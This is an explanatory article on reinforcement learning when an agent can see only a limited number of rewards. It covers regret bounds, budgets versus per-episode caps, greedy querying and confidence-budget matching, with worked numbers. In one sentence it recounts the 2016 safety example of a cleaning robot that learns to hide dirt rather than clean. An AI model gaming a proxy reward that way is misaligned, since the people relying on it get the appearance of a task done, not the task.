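# Reinforcement learning with a limited number of reward queries

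## Learning from rewards that must be requested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, a numerical score. In the standard setting, the agent sees a reward after every action. In a smaller line of research, the agent still sees everything else that happens, but it sees the reward for an action only if it requests it, and it can make only a limited number of these requests, called reward queries. Researchers in this area study how much the limit unavoidably reduces performance and which actions the agent should ask about.

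Self-driving cars illustrate why reward queries are limited. A car can log every manoeuvre with almost no effort, but judging whether a manoeuvre was any good takes a trained person's time. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, was drawn from driving logs covering 6.39 million miles. An automatic filter for rare, difficult situations kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the whole. The dataset has 4,021 difficult segments of 20 seconds each. In a segment that gets a human grade, raters find one critical moment, pick three paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and score each path from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or poor progress. Waymo released these scores for 479 segments.

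Raters at Waymo grade candidate paths to evaluate driving models. This is close to a query problem, except that no agent chooses which paths they grade. Poutine, one of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, used a score built from such ratings as its reward in reinforcement learning, and it outperformed the other entries they discuss in detail. When human grades serve as rewards, somebody has to decide which manoeuvres to grade.

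Users' patience can run short, as well as labour. In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) also mention driving, but their first example is a recommendation system whose users get annoyed if they must keep rating its suggestions.

### Episodes, policies and regret

The usual mathematical model is the episodic Markov decision process. An episode is one run of H steps. At each step the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It then earns a random reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a random next state. The average reward and the transition probabilities (the chances of landing in each possible next state) depend only on the current state, the action and the step. The process is called "Markov" because how the agent reached the current state makes no difference. The agent starts out knowing neither the average rewards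 nor the transition probabilities. There can be S × A × H different average rewards to learn, so even a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps can have 200.

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state at every step. Its value from a given state is the average total reward it earns from that state to the end of the episode. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) use these definitions in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

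A made-up example with H = 2 shows how value works. A car is behind a slow truck. Staying in lane earns 0.5 and leaves the car behind the truck. Pulling out earns only 0.3, because it is a little risky, but with probability 0.8 it puts the car on open road, where the second step earns 0.9. With probability 0.2 the car is still stuck, and the best it can do in the second step is 0.5. Now compare the two first moves:

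- Staying in lane is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.
- Pulling out is worth 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.12.

The optimal policy is to pull out, although that action has the lower immediate reward. The calculation runs backwards from the value of the last step to the choice at the first, and the same method works for longer episodes. It also needs every number in the example, so an agent that never learns what open road is worth cannot tell that pulling out is better.

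Regret measures how much an agent loses while it is still learning. Write V(π, s) for the value of policy π from starting state s, and V⋆(s) for the value of an optimal policy from there. If the agent follows policy πₜ in episode t, starting from state sₜ, its regret over T episodes is

Reg(T) = Σₜ [V⋆(sₜ) − V(πₜ, sₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A car that always stays behind the truck loses 0.12 per episode, so its regret is 120 after 1,000 episodes. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes T means the agent has stopped improving. Chi and colleagues report that when all rewards are visible, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(SAH³T) once T is at least SAH, and that a known algorithm reaches this order up to logarithmic factors. Under √T growth, four times as many episodes double the regret, so the average loss per episode halves. The √(SAH³T) order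 is the natural benchmark for an agent that sees fewer rewards.

Regret also includes the losses from an agent's experiments, so trying an unfamiliar action may bring useful information but adds to regret if the action is bad. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) treat this trade-off between exploration (gathering information) and exploitation (using what the agent already knows) as central to learning by interaction.

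### Optimism in a two-armed problem

The trade-off is easiest to see in a bandit problem, where there is a single state and each episode has a single step. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of A actions, called arms, and earns a random reward whose average depends on the arm. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines that look the same but pay differently. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and earns a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

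The agent can estimate an arm's average reward from the rewards it has seen, but an estimate from only a few rewards may be inaccurate. So it keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that contains the true average with high probability. In round t, Efroni and colleagues set the interval for an arm with n observed rewards to the observed average plus or minus √(3 ln(At) / 2n). The interval narrows as n grows, but halving its width takes about four times as many observations.

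Optimism means acting as if each arm were as good as the top of its interval. The algorithm that does this in bandit problems is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. Suppose there are two arms and the agent has reached round 1,000 with these results:

| | Rewards seen | Observed average | Half-width of interval | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.119 | 0.719 |
| Arm 2 | 199 | 0.50 | 0.239 | 0.739 |

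UCB picks arm 2 because, although arm 2 has the worse average, the agent knows less about it and it could still be the better arm. If the observed averages don't change, the agent keeps choosing arm 2 for about forty rounds. By then arm 2's interval has narrowed enough that its upper limit drops below arm 1's, and the agent switches back.

Yevgeny Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) limits how many times UCB can pick a worse arm, using almost the same interval, with ln t in place of ln(At). Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's true average and the worse arm's. As long as the intervals hold, the best arm's upper limit is at least its true average, and the worse arm's upper limit exceeds its true average by at most the full width of its interval. UCB can therefore prefer the worse arm only while that width is at least Δ, which over T rounds allows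 at most about 6 ln T / Δ² plays. Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.1 allows up to about 5,500 plays of the worse arm, and a gap of 0.3 about 610. The limit on total loss also falls, from about 550 to about 180, even though each play of the worse arm loses more reward when the gap is larger.

All of this relies on the agent seeing the reward each time it plays, because the interval narrows only when the agent sees a reward. Suppose the agent in the table cannot see any more rewards from round 1,000 on. The counts stay at 800 and 199. Both upper limits rise slowly with the logarithm, but arm 2's rises slightly faster, so it stays above arm 1's. Plain UCB would then choose arm 2 in every remaining round, losing 0.1 each time if the observed averages are right. Only observed rewards can correct the agent's optimism, so it matters a great deal where the agent uses its limited queries.

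The same principle applies to longer episodes. Chi and colleagues describe an algorithm called upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), which estimates the transition probabilities from how often each next state has followed each action. It then computes values backwards from the last step, as in the truck example, but adds a larger bonus to actions the agent has tried less. The agent follows the policy that looks best under these inflated values. In their version, the agent knows the rewards as soon as it sees them. With reward queries, the agent is uncertain about both the transitions and the rewards. It learns about the transitions from every episode without using up its query budget, but it learns about the rewards only by asking for them.

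### The order of events

In the model of Efroni and colleagues, episode t goes as follows:

1. The agent sees the starting state and settles on a policy, using what it has learned so far.
2. It follows the policy for H steps and sees all the states it passes through and the actions it takes.
3. It learns its query budget B(t), the total number of reward queries allowed up to and including this episode.
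4. It chooses which of the H steps to ask about, if any.
5. It sees the rewards of those steps and no others.

The agent may request at most B(t) rewards in total over episodes 1 to t. The budget can grow over time but never shrinks, and unused queries carry over. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case B(t) = Ht, where the agent can request every reward. If a trip consists of 20 manoeuvres and B(t) = t, then after 1,000 trips the car has earned 20,000 rewards and seen at most 1,000 of them.

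The agent chooses its queries after the episode, when it has seen everything that happened, so it can skip a familiar stretch of road and ask about the odd moment at the junction. The states, actions and rewards earned in the episode are the same whether or not the agent sees the rewards, whereas in other models each query subtracts from the reward. The agent may also learn its query budget before it acts, but the guarantees that Efroni and colleagues prove for their main method do not require this.

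Regret still includes every reward, whether or not the agent observes it. The car that queries the reward for one manoeuvre in twenty is evaluated on all twenty. After the queries run out, the agent must keep acting on what it knows, and its losses continue to add up.

### Unseen rewards and sparse rewards

Rewards that must be requested differ from sparse rewards, which are nearly always zero. For example, a game has sparse rewards if it gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for every move before that. The agent still sees each zero, so it learns that the move earned nothing in that position. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) makes the same distinction. Sparse rewards are always observable, whereas an unobservable reward may be large without the agent knowing it.

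Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It gets the reward for any coin it picks up, but it sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, even though the agent then never sees the reward. An optimistic agent does not find that policy. It rates both coins equally highly, so it takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't see the reward, it has no reason to revise its estimate, and it does the same again. More frequent nonzero rewards elsewhere do not help. When the zeros in the empty cells are replaced with visible penalties that grow with the distance to the large coin, the optimistic agent still goes for the small one.

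In the corridor, the agent must take an action it knows to be bad before it can see the reward, which makes the problem harder in this respect than the budget model of Efroni and colleagues. In that model, an optimistic agent can act on its estimates and then request the reward, as long as it has queries left.

Rewards can be both mostly zero and hidden until the agent asks for them. The agent must then use a query even to learn that a reward is zero. Efroni and colleagues measure reward sparsity by |L_R|, the number of combinations of state, action and step whose reward is not zero. In the toy problem with 200 combinations, |L_R| might be 5. An agent that knows this number can manage with fewer queries, even though it does not know which five combinations have nonzero rewards.

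### A budget is not a cap

A query budget limits the running total of queries, so unused queries carry over to later episodes, whereas a per-episode cap lets nothing carry over. For example, with a budget of B(t) = t, a car that made no queries on 50 routine trips has 51 available on its 51st. If that trip is unusual, the car can have all 20 of its manoeuvres graded. Under a cap of one query per episode, it could have only one graded.

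Any agent that respects a cap of one also stays within the budget B(t) = t, so a guarantee for the cap also holds for the budget. The reverse may not hold, because an algorithm that meets its guarantee by saving queries and using them in bursts may break the cap.

The literature does not consistently distinguish a budget on total queries from a cap on queries per episode. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), Chatterji and colleagues describe the model of Efroni and colleagues as one that limits the number of queries per episode. Efroni and colleagues use similar words when they conclude that asking "once per episode" can be enough, but their proof is for the budget B(t) = t, which allows an average of at most one query per episode. Their formal constraint is always on the running total. They mention budgets that expire and limits on how many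 unused queries an agent may save as variations for future work. The distinction matters in practice for human graders, since a budget suits someone who can look at twenty clips on Friday, while a cap suits someone who can spare ten seconds after each trip.

### The 2016 proposal and the 2021 model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early statement of the problem, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers might want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training run, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt may learn to hide it. The paper calls the general difficulty scalable oversight, and one framework it proposes is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in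 which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is judged on its performance across all of them.

They distinguish an active version, in which the agent requests the rewards it would find most useful, from a random version, in which rewards are revealed at random. As a baseline, they suggest discarding the episodes whose rewards the agent didn't see and running an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which they expect to be very slow. They hope the episodes with unseen rewards can still help, for instance by teaching the agent how the environment behaves, or by letting it apply a reward predictor trained on the episodes whose rewards it did see.

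The first proposed test is deliberately easy. An agent learns a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart or swinging up a pendulum, but sees the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The test is whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every episode. Atari games come next, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests, such as how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. Later tests would use tasks with more complex rewards, perhaps supplied directly by a person. Ten percent is a lot by the standards of the later theory. With 200-step episodes, the agent sees an average of 20 rewards per episode, though it doesn't choose which ones.

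The 2016 proposal included a goal and some experiments, but no theorem about how many rewards an agent needs. Five years later, Efroni and colleagues formalised the active setting, treating the budget B(t) as a hard limit and measuring performance by regret. They analysed bandit problems, including those with linear rewards, and episodic reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a version in which the behaviour has already been recorded and the learner chooses B steps to have labelled. The part of the error that depends on the labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

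## What a limited number of queries must cost

The loss from limited queries is easiest to work out in a bandit problem. Suppose there are A arms and T rounds, and the agent can observe only B of the rewards it earns. If it divides its queries evenly, it observes B/A rewards from each arm. The average of n random rewards is typically off by about 1/√n, so the agent can estimate each arm's average only to within about √(A/B). It can't reliably distinguish two arms that differ by less than this. If it settles on the worse one, it has no queries left to correct the mistake, so it can lose about √(A/B) in every round, or T√(A/B) in total.

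With 4 arms, 10,000 rounds and 400 queries, the agent sees 100 rewards per arm, knows each average to within about 0.1, and can expect a regret of about 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. If it could see every reward, B would equal T and the same formula would give √(AT) = 200. Both figures leave out constant factors. An agent that sees 4% of its rewards therefore has about five times the regret of one that sees them all. Regret falls slowly as queries are added. Halving it from 1,000 takes 1,600 queries in total, and reducing it to 200 takes all 10,000.

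This reasoning assumes that the agent divides its queries evenly. An agent might instead drop the bad arms early and use its remaining queries on the good ones. This helps a lot on some problems, but there are always others where it doesn't.

### The lower bound

Efroni and colleagues prove this for every possible strategy. Take any strategy that makes at most B queries on average, whatever the bandit problem. With two or more arms, there is some problem on which its expected regret satisfies

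E[Reg(T)] ≥ (1/140) · min{T√(A/B), T}.

The second term in the minimum matters only when there are fewer queries than arms.

The proof constructs a hard problem for any given strategy. It starts with a problem in which every arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The strategy has T plays and B queries to share among A arms, so at least one arm gets at most 5T/(4A) plays and at most 15B/A queries on average. The proof then raises this arm's chance of a reward of 1 from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, where ε = √(A/B)/35. This arm is now the best one, but the strategy can distinguish the two problems only through the rewards it queries, and it queries this arm too rarely for the change to raise the arm's expected number of plays by more than T/8. The strategy therefore plays the best arm in at most three quarters of the rounds on average. It loses ε in each of the other rounds, so its expected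 total loss is at least εT/4 = T√(A/B)/140.

In the example with 400 queries, ε is about 0.003 and the guaranteed loss is only about 7, far below 1,000. The constant 1/140 reflects the way the proof was constructed more than the difficulty of the problem. The proof does establish how the loss must grow with T, A and B, and some algorithms have regret that grows in the same way. The bound also applies to an agent that only has to stay within its budget on average. The algorithms that match the bound's growth never exceed their budgets, so a softer limit would help little in the worst case.

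### Rewards set by an adversary

The T/√B pattern is older than the budget model. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, trace it to label-efficient prediction, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997. In this problem, the actions have no fixed average rewards because an adversary can set each action's loss arbitrarily in each round. Regret compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. A query is also more informative than in a bandit problem, because it reveals the losses of all the actions in that round. For example, someone who follows one of several weather forecasters each day can grade all of them on any day they check whether it rained.

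Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, found upper and lower bounds that match for a fixed number of queries. The best achievable regret is of order T√(ln A/B). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe an algorithm that reaches it:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each action, all equal at first, and picks an action at random in proportion to the weights.
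2. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p, slightly below B/T, and makes a query only on heads.
3. After a query, it multiplies each action's weight by exp(−η × loss/p), where η sets the speed of learning.

Dividing each observed loss by p, the probability of asking, makes up for the rounds the agent didn't see. If p is 1/25, each loss it sees counts 25 times. The agent flips a coin to decide when to ask because an adversary who knew a fixed schedule could make a bad action look good in exactly the rounds when the agent asks.

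With probability at least 1 − δ, this agent stays within B queries and has regret of at most

2T√(ln A/B) + 6T√(ln(4A/δ)/B).

For 4 actions, 10,000 rounds, 400 queries and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8,400, while the worst possible regret is 10,000. Guarantees of this kind can be nearly uninformative at realistic problem sizes even when their order is the best possible. A lazy version of the algorithm repeats its last action until it makes another query. It has the same bound on expected regret as long as the adversary fixes the losses in advance, and it changes its action at most as often as it makes queries.

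For two actions, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound of 0.14 T/√B on the expected loss. In their proof, the agent has to predict each toss of a coin that favours either heads or tails by 1/(4√B). With 400 queries, the coin comes up on its favoured side 51.25% of the time. After seeing 400 tosses, the agent will still be wrong about which side the coin favours at least 28% of the time. Each prediction of the wrong side adds 0.025 to the expected loss, so over 10,000 rounds the expected loss is at least 0.28 × 0.025 × 10,000 = 70. The coin has fixed odds and no adversary interferes with it, so the bound also applies to two-armed bandit problems with fixed average rewards.

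Audibert and Bubeck compare four versions of the adversarial problem, which differ in what the agent sees and how often. The numbers in brackets are for the running example, with constants dropped.

| What the agent sees | In every round | In B rounds of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of all actions | √(T ln A) (118) | T√(ln A/B) (589) |
| Reward of the chosen action only | √(AT) (200) | T√(A/B) (1,000) |

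In both rows, limiting the queries multiplies the regret by √(T/B), which is 5 here. Seeing all the actions at once replaces the factor √A with √(ln A). This makes little difference with 4 actions, but with 1,000 it reduces the factor from 32 to 2.6.

The lower right cell is the closest to the budget model. Audibert and Bubeck proved the first lower bound for it and removed a logarithmic factor from the upper bound for adversaries that fix the rewards in advance. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, later proved a lower bound with the constant 1/16, which makes the bound about 62 in the example. The order T√(A/B) is the same as Efroni and colleagues found for rewards with fixed averages. An adversary who controls the rewards therefore doesn't increase the order of the regret when the comparison is with a single fixed action.

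Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that the average loss per round, √(ln A/B), depends on the number of queries and not on the number of rounds, so the number of queries acts as the sample size. An agent can therefore ask about a vanishing share of rounds and still have its average loss per round go to zero, if its total number of queries grows even slightly faster than log T × log log T. The loss would shrink extremely slowly at that rate, though. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) shows that a different kind of query, which reveals the best action of the round, can beat the T/√B rate.

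### Problems that need fewer queries

These lower bounds all concern the worst case, in which the gap between the best arm and the next is around √(A/B), just too small to detect. If the gap is much larger, the agent can detect it with the queries it has. If it is much smaller, the agent may never detect it, but loses little by choosing the wrong arm.

*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) works out how many queries an agent needs on a given problem. It considers agents that, on every problem, play each worse arm a number of times that grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Such an agent must query each worse arm at least on the order of ln T/Δ² times, where Δ is that arm's gap. In ordinary bandit theory the same requirement applies to plays, but here a play counts only if the agent queries its reward.

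The agent has to query the best arm too. In an ordinary bandit problem, it plays that arm most of the time and sees the reward without having to query it. When rewards are seen only through queries, the agent must use some of them to confirm that the arm it favours is better. For two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, the theorem requires about 8 ln T/Δ² queries across both arms in the long run. With a gap of Δ = 0.3 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 1,230 queries.

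If two arms tie for best, on the order of ln T queries is no longer enough for the usual families of reward distributions, although such a tie does no harm in an ordinary bandit problem. The agent can't tell a tie from a tiny gap, so it has to keep querying.

Merlis and colleagues also show that an agent's regret grows in proportion to T until it has made enough queries. Their result assumes that, on every problem, the agent plays the best arms at least as often as it would by choosing at random. With A arms and normal rewards of variance 1, an agent that queries a worse arm with gap Δ no more than 1/(4AΔ²) times on average must play it in at least T/(2A) rounds. For example, with 4 arms and a gap of 0.1, an agent that queries the worse arm six times or fewer on average must play it in at least one-eighth of the rounds.

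Mitra and Gopalan study a different kind of easy problem, in which an adversary sets losses that change little over time. They measure the change by Q, the sum of the squared distances between each round's losses and the average losses. When a query reveals all the losses, their algorithm has regret of order √(QT ln A/B). The general bound T√(ln A/B) has T in place of Q, so their bound is much smaller when the losses are nearly constant. They also prove that no algorithm can improve the bound's dependence on Q and B.

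### Linear rewards and unequal costs

In the problems so far, a query about one arm reveals nothing about the others. But in a linear bandit, each arm is described by d numbers, such as the length of a news story and how much it deals with sport, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for all arms, so a query about one story helps it judge others that it has never shown anyone. There can also be infinitely many arms.

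The same law holds with d in place of √A. When the options are all the lists of d numbers between −1 and 1, Efroni and colleagues prove that every agent with at most B queries has expected regret of at least dT/(80√B) on some problem. The number of options does not appear in this bound. In the bad problem, each weight is either +1/√B or −1/√B. The best option has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a −1 wherever it is negative, so the agent only needs to get d signs right. B noisy rewards aren't enough to determine any one sign reliably, because switching it changes each reward by at most 2/√B, which is too little to detect reliably through the noise. Each sign the agent gets wrong adds to its regret in every round, and these losses add up over the d weights.

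Queries may also differ in cost. It takes someone three minutes to rate a song and two hours to rate a film. If a query about arm a uses up c(a) units of the budget, the lower bound becomes

(1/140) · min{T√(Σₐ c(a) / (B(1 + ln A))), T}.

The total cost of querying each arm once replaces the number of arms in the bound. If three arms cost 1 each to query and the fourth costs 25, the total is 28. It would be 4 if every arm cost 1, so the bound is √7, or about 2.6, times as high.

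The proof also covers an agent that ignores the expensive arm. It has two cases, depending on how often the agent plays that arm when all the arms are equally good. If the agent plays it in less than half of the rounds, the proof makes the arm slightly better than the others. If the agent plays it more often, the proof makes it slightly worse. In both cases the agent can't make enough queries to notice the difference.

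### When the queries arrive

A budget that grows over time adds another difficulty, since the agent may have to act for a long time before it can ask much. For a budget B(t), Efroni and colleagues show that regret must be at least of the order of

Σₜ √(A/B(t)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

with each term counting as at most 1, apart from logarithmic factors. To see why, stop the clock at some round t. The agent has made at most B(t) queries by then, so the basic bound gives a loss of order t√(A/B(t)) on some problem. Regret never goes down afterwards, so the bound for the worst stopping time also holds at the end. The largest of these values is at least the sum above divided by 1 + ln T. With queries of equal cost, the precise bound divides the sum by 140(1 + ln T) and each term by √(1 + ln A).

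The sum makes it easy to compare schedules. The last column below gives its value for 4 arms, 10,000 rounds and about 400 queries in total, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Budget | B(t) | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all at the start | B₀ | T√(A/B₀) | 1,000 |
| Polynomial | tᶜ, with c = 0.65 in the example | √A · T^(1 − c/2) | 1,500 |
| Replenished by B₀ every N rounds | B₀(1 + ⌊t/N⌋), with B₀ = 40 and N = 1,000 | √(ATN/B₀) | 1,600 |
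| Linear | εt, with ε = 0.04 | √(AT/ε) | 1,900 |
| All at the end | 0 until the last B₀ rounds, then B₀ | T | 9,600 |

Receiving the queries gradually less than doubles the agent's regret compared with having them all at the start. Receiving them at the end is much worse, because by then the agent has played 9,600 rounds without seeing any rewards and has only 400 left in which to use what it learns. With a linear budget, which lets the agent query a fixed share of rounds, regret still grows at the usual √T rate. If the agent sees 10% of its rewards, its regret is about √10, or 3.2, times what it would be with all of them.

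Efroni and colleagues find that, for bandits and linear bandits, knowing the future budget does not change the order of the worst-case regret, even though it would help an agent decide whether to save queries or use them. Algorithms that know only the current budget already match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Greedy querying

The simplest of these algorithms asks whenever it can. It works with contexts, which are pieces of information that the agent receives before it acts, such as what kind of visitor has come to a news site. The best arm may be different in each context. Greedy querying takes any ordinary learning algorithm that expects to see all its rewards and wraps a rule around it. In each round, the agent does the following:

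1. It sees the context and the current budget.
2. If it has a query left, it gets the next policy from the learning algorithm, acts on it, asks for the reward and passes the reward on to the algorithm.
3. If it has no query left, it picks at random one of the policies that the algorithm has produced so far and acts on that. The algorithm learns nothing from this round.

The learning algorithm never notices that queries are limited. It sees a shorter problem in which every reward is visible.

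The running example shows why this works. If all 400 queries are available at the start, the agent learns for the first 400 rounds. A good bandit algorithm has regret of about √(4 × 400) = 40 over those rounds, or 0.1 per round on average. A policy picked at random from them therefore has the same average regret. Replaying such policies for the remaining 9,600 rounds adds 960, which brings the total to 1,000, again equal to T√(A/B).

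The agent picks a random past policy because a bound on total regret only weakly limits the regret of any particular policy. The most recent policy, for example, may be one the algorithm was using to explore.

Efroni and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee. Suppose the learning algorithm has regret of at most αn^β over any number n of rounds. Then greedy querying has expected regret of at most

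αT^β + Σₜ α/B(t)^(1−β).

(An additive constant in the algorithm's regret would add a smaller term.) MOSS is Audibert and Bubeck's refinement of UCB. Using a version that doesn't need to know T gives regret of order Σₜ √(A/B(t)), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For linear bandits, using OFUL, a standard optimistic algorithm, gives d Σₜ 1/√B(t) up to logarithmic factors, which also matches the corresponding lower bound.

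The guarantee requires the contexts to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that a policy that did well on past contexts does equally well on new ones. It also requires the budget to be fixed in advance, so that it can't depend on what happens during learning.

Efroni and colleagues give another reason why asking early works. They show that saving queries for later has no advantage in a problem with no contexts, where the agent sees only the rewards it asks for. For any strategy that makes at most B queries in T rounds, another strategy has the same expected regret and makes all its queries in the first B rounds.

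The proof reorders the rounds. Suppose a strategy plays arm 1 ten times without querying the reward, then plays arm 2 and queries its reward. The first ten rounds provide no new information, so they can't affect the decision to query arm 2. The strategy can therefore play and query arm 2 first, then play arm 1 ten times. It plays each arm as often as before, so the expected regret is the same. Repeating this swap moves all the queries to the front.

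With contexts, the swap no longer works, because the agent can choose to play arm 2 earlier but can't control when each visitor arrives.

### How greedy querying fails

Greedy querying can go badly wrong when there are multiple contexts. Efroni and colleagues show this with an example that has two contexts and two arms in each. In every round, the budget grows by one query with probability 1/2. An adversary picks context 1 whenever the budget grows and context 2 whenever it doesn't.

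The greedy agent uses each query as soon as it arrives, so it uses all of them in context 1. It has no queries left for context 2 and never sees a reward there. In context 2, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The agent has no information about which is which, so the adversary can make the good arm the one that the agent plays less often. Context 2 comes up in half of the rounds on average, and the agent plays the good arm in at most half of those. Its expected regret is therefore at least T/4, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

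This happens even though the agent has plenty of queries. The budget averages t/2 after t rounds, so over 10,000 rounds the agent can see about 5,000 rewards and still loses at least 2,500. If the budget grew at the same rate but were fixed in advance, and contexts were drawn at random, the same agent's loss would grow at the usual √T rate. The two arms in context 1 have the same average reward, so none of those 5,000 queries helps the agent choose better.

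The same problem can arise without an adversary. In a second version of the example, the contexts come up at random with equal probability and the budget grows only in context 1, and regret again grows in proportion to T. Imagine a self-driving car that makes half its trips in dry weather and half in rain, and a reviewer who offers to grade one more manoeuvre after each dry trip. A greedy agent keeps having its dry trips graded and never learns anything about driving in the rain. For this to happen, it is enough that the queries tend to arrive in situations the agent already knows.

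The agent could easily have avoided this by saving a few queries for the rain. To do that, it needs a way to determine when it has enough data on dry roads to stop querying. Confidence-budget matching does this by comparing the width of the agent's confidence intervals with the size of the query budget.

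## Asking only when uncertain

Confidence-budget matching (CBM) is a rule for deciding when a reward is worth a query. Efroni and colleagues designed it as an addition to existing optimistic algorithms such as UCB. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It sees the context, if there is one, and takes the action that the optimistic algorithm picks.
2. It learns the current budget B(t).
3. It works out the width of its confidence interval for that action, from the lower limit to the upper limit.
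4. It asks for the reward if the width is at least α/√B(t). Otherwise it saves the query.

The number α depends on the problem, and for a bandit problem with A arms it is √A times a logarithmic factor. The threshold α/√B(t) falls as the budget grows, so an agent with a small budget asks only about actions it knows little about. With a larger budget, it can also refine estimates that are already fairly good.

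### A share for each arm

After n queries of an arm, the width of its interval is proportional to 1/√n. The agent keeps asking about the arm while 1/√n is above √(A/B), that is, while n is below B/A. (The same logarithmic factor on both sides cancels.) So in a bandit problem, CBM only has to count queries, and the agent asks about an arm only if this keeps the arm's total at or below B(t)/A. With 4 arms and 400 queries, each arm gets at most 100. These limits add up to the budget, so the agent can't exceed it, and it can't use up queries on an arm it plays often that it may later need for another.

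The earlier agent lost access to rewards after seeing 800 from arm 1 and 199 from arm 2. If it had started with 999 queries and followed the count rule, it could have used at most 499 on arm 1. After 199 queries of arm 2, it would still have 300 left for that arm, to use whenever it looked promising.

If queries differ in cost, the agent can query each arm up to B/Σc times, where B is the budget and Σc is the total cost of querying every arm once. Suppose three arms cost 1 per query and a fourth costs 25, so Σc is 28. With a budget of 400, each arm gets 14 queries, but the fourth arm's queries use 350 of the 400 units.

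The version that Efroni and colleagues analyse, CBM-UCB, is much more cautious. The width of an interval after n queries is √(6 ln(At)/n), and the agent asks only if this is at least

4√(6 ln(At) Σc / B(t)).

Squaring both sides gives n ≤ B(t)/(16Σc). Efroni and colleagues give the equivalent count rule as n ≤ B(t)/(4Σc). This appears to be a slip, because the 4 in the threshold becomes 16 when squared. With 4 arms and 400 queries of equal cost, the width rule allows 7 queries per arm, or 28 in total, and the printed count rule allows 26 per arm, or 104 in total, so both leave most of the budget unused.

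The width rule's caution also delays the first query until the budget reaches 16A, which is 64 for four arms. If the budget at round t is 0.04t, that happens in round 1,600. Efroni and colleagues add this waiting time to the regret. They concede that their rule is wasteful in bandit problems and that a count rule would give better constants. They use widths because their proof then carries over to problems where counting queries per arm makes no sense.

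### Why the agent never overspends

The first half of the proof for CBM-UCB shows that the agent always has a query left when the rule requires one. Suppose each query uses one unit of the budget and the agent has made n queries by round T.

Each time the agent asked, the width divided by the threshold was at least 1. So n is at most the sum of these ratios over all the rounds in which it asked. The budget never shrinks, so each ratio is at most √B(T)/(4√A) times 1/√k, where k is the number of earlier queries of that arm (or 1 if there were none). For an arm with nₐ queries, the terms 1/√k add up to at most 4√nₐ. Over all the arms, the square roots √nₐ add up to at most √(An), with equality when every arm has the same number of queries. Putting this together,

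n ≤ √B(T)/(4√A) × 4√(An) = √(B(T) · n),

and therefore n ≤ B(T).

The threshold includes a 4 to cancel the 4 in the sum. The sum is in fact closer to 2√nₐ for large nₐ, which is one reason the rule leaves so much of the budget unused. This half of the proof doesn't assume that the confidence intervals are correct, so the agent stays within its budget whatever rewards it observes.

### How much the agent can lose

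The second half of the proof bounds the regret. In round t, the chance that any interval misses its arm's true average is at most 1/t², and these failures add less than 2 to the expected regret over the whole run. In all other rounds, the loss is at most the width of the played arm's interval, because the agent picks arms optimistically.

In rounds when the agent asks, the intervals narrow just as they do in ordinary UCB, so the losses add up to at most about √(24AT ln(AT)). This is the usual √(AT) order with a logarithmic factor. In rounds when it doesn't ask, the interval is narrower than the threshold, so the loss is below the threshold too. Altogether, regret is of order

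√(AT) + Σₜ √(A/B(t)),

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound.

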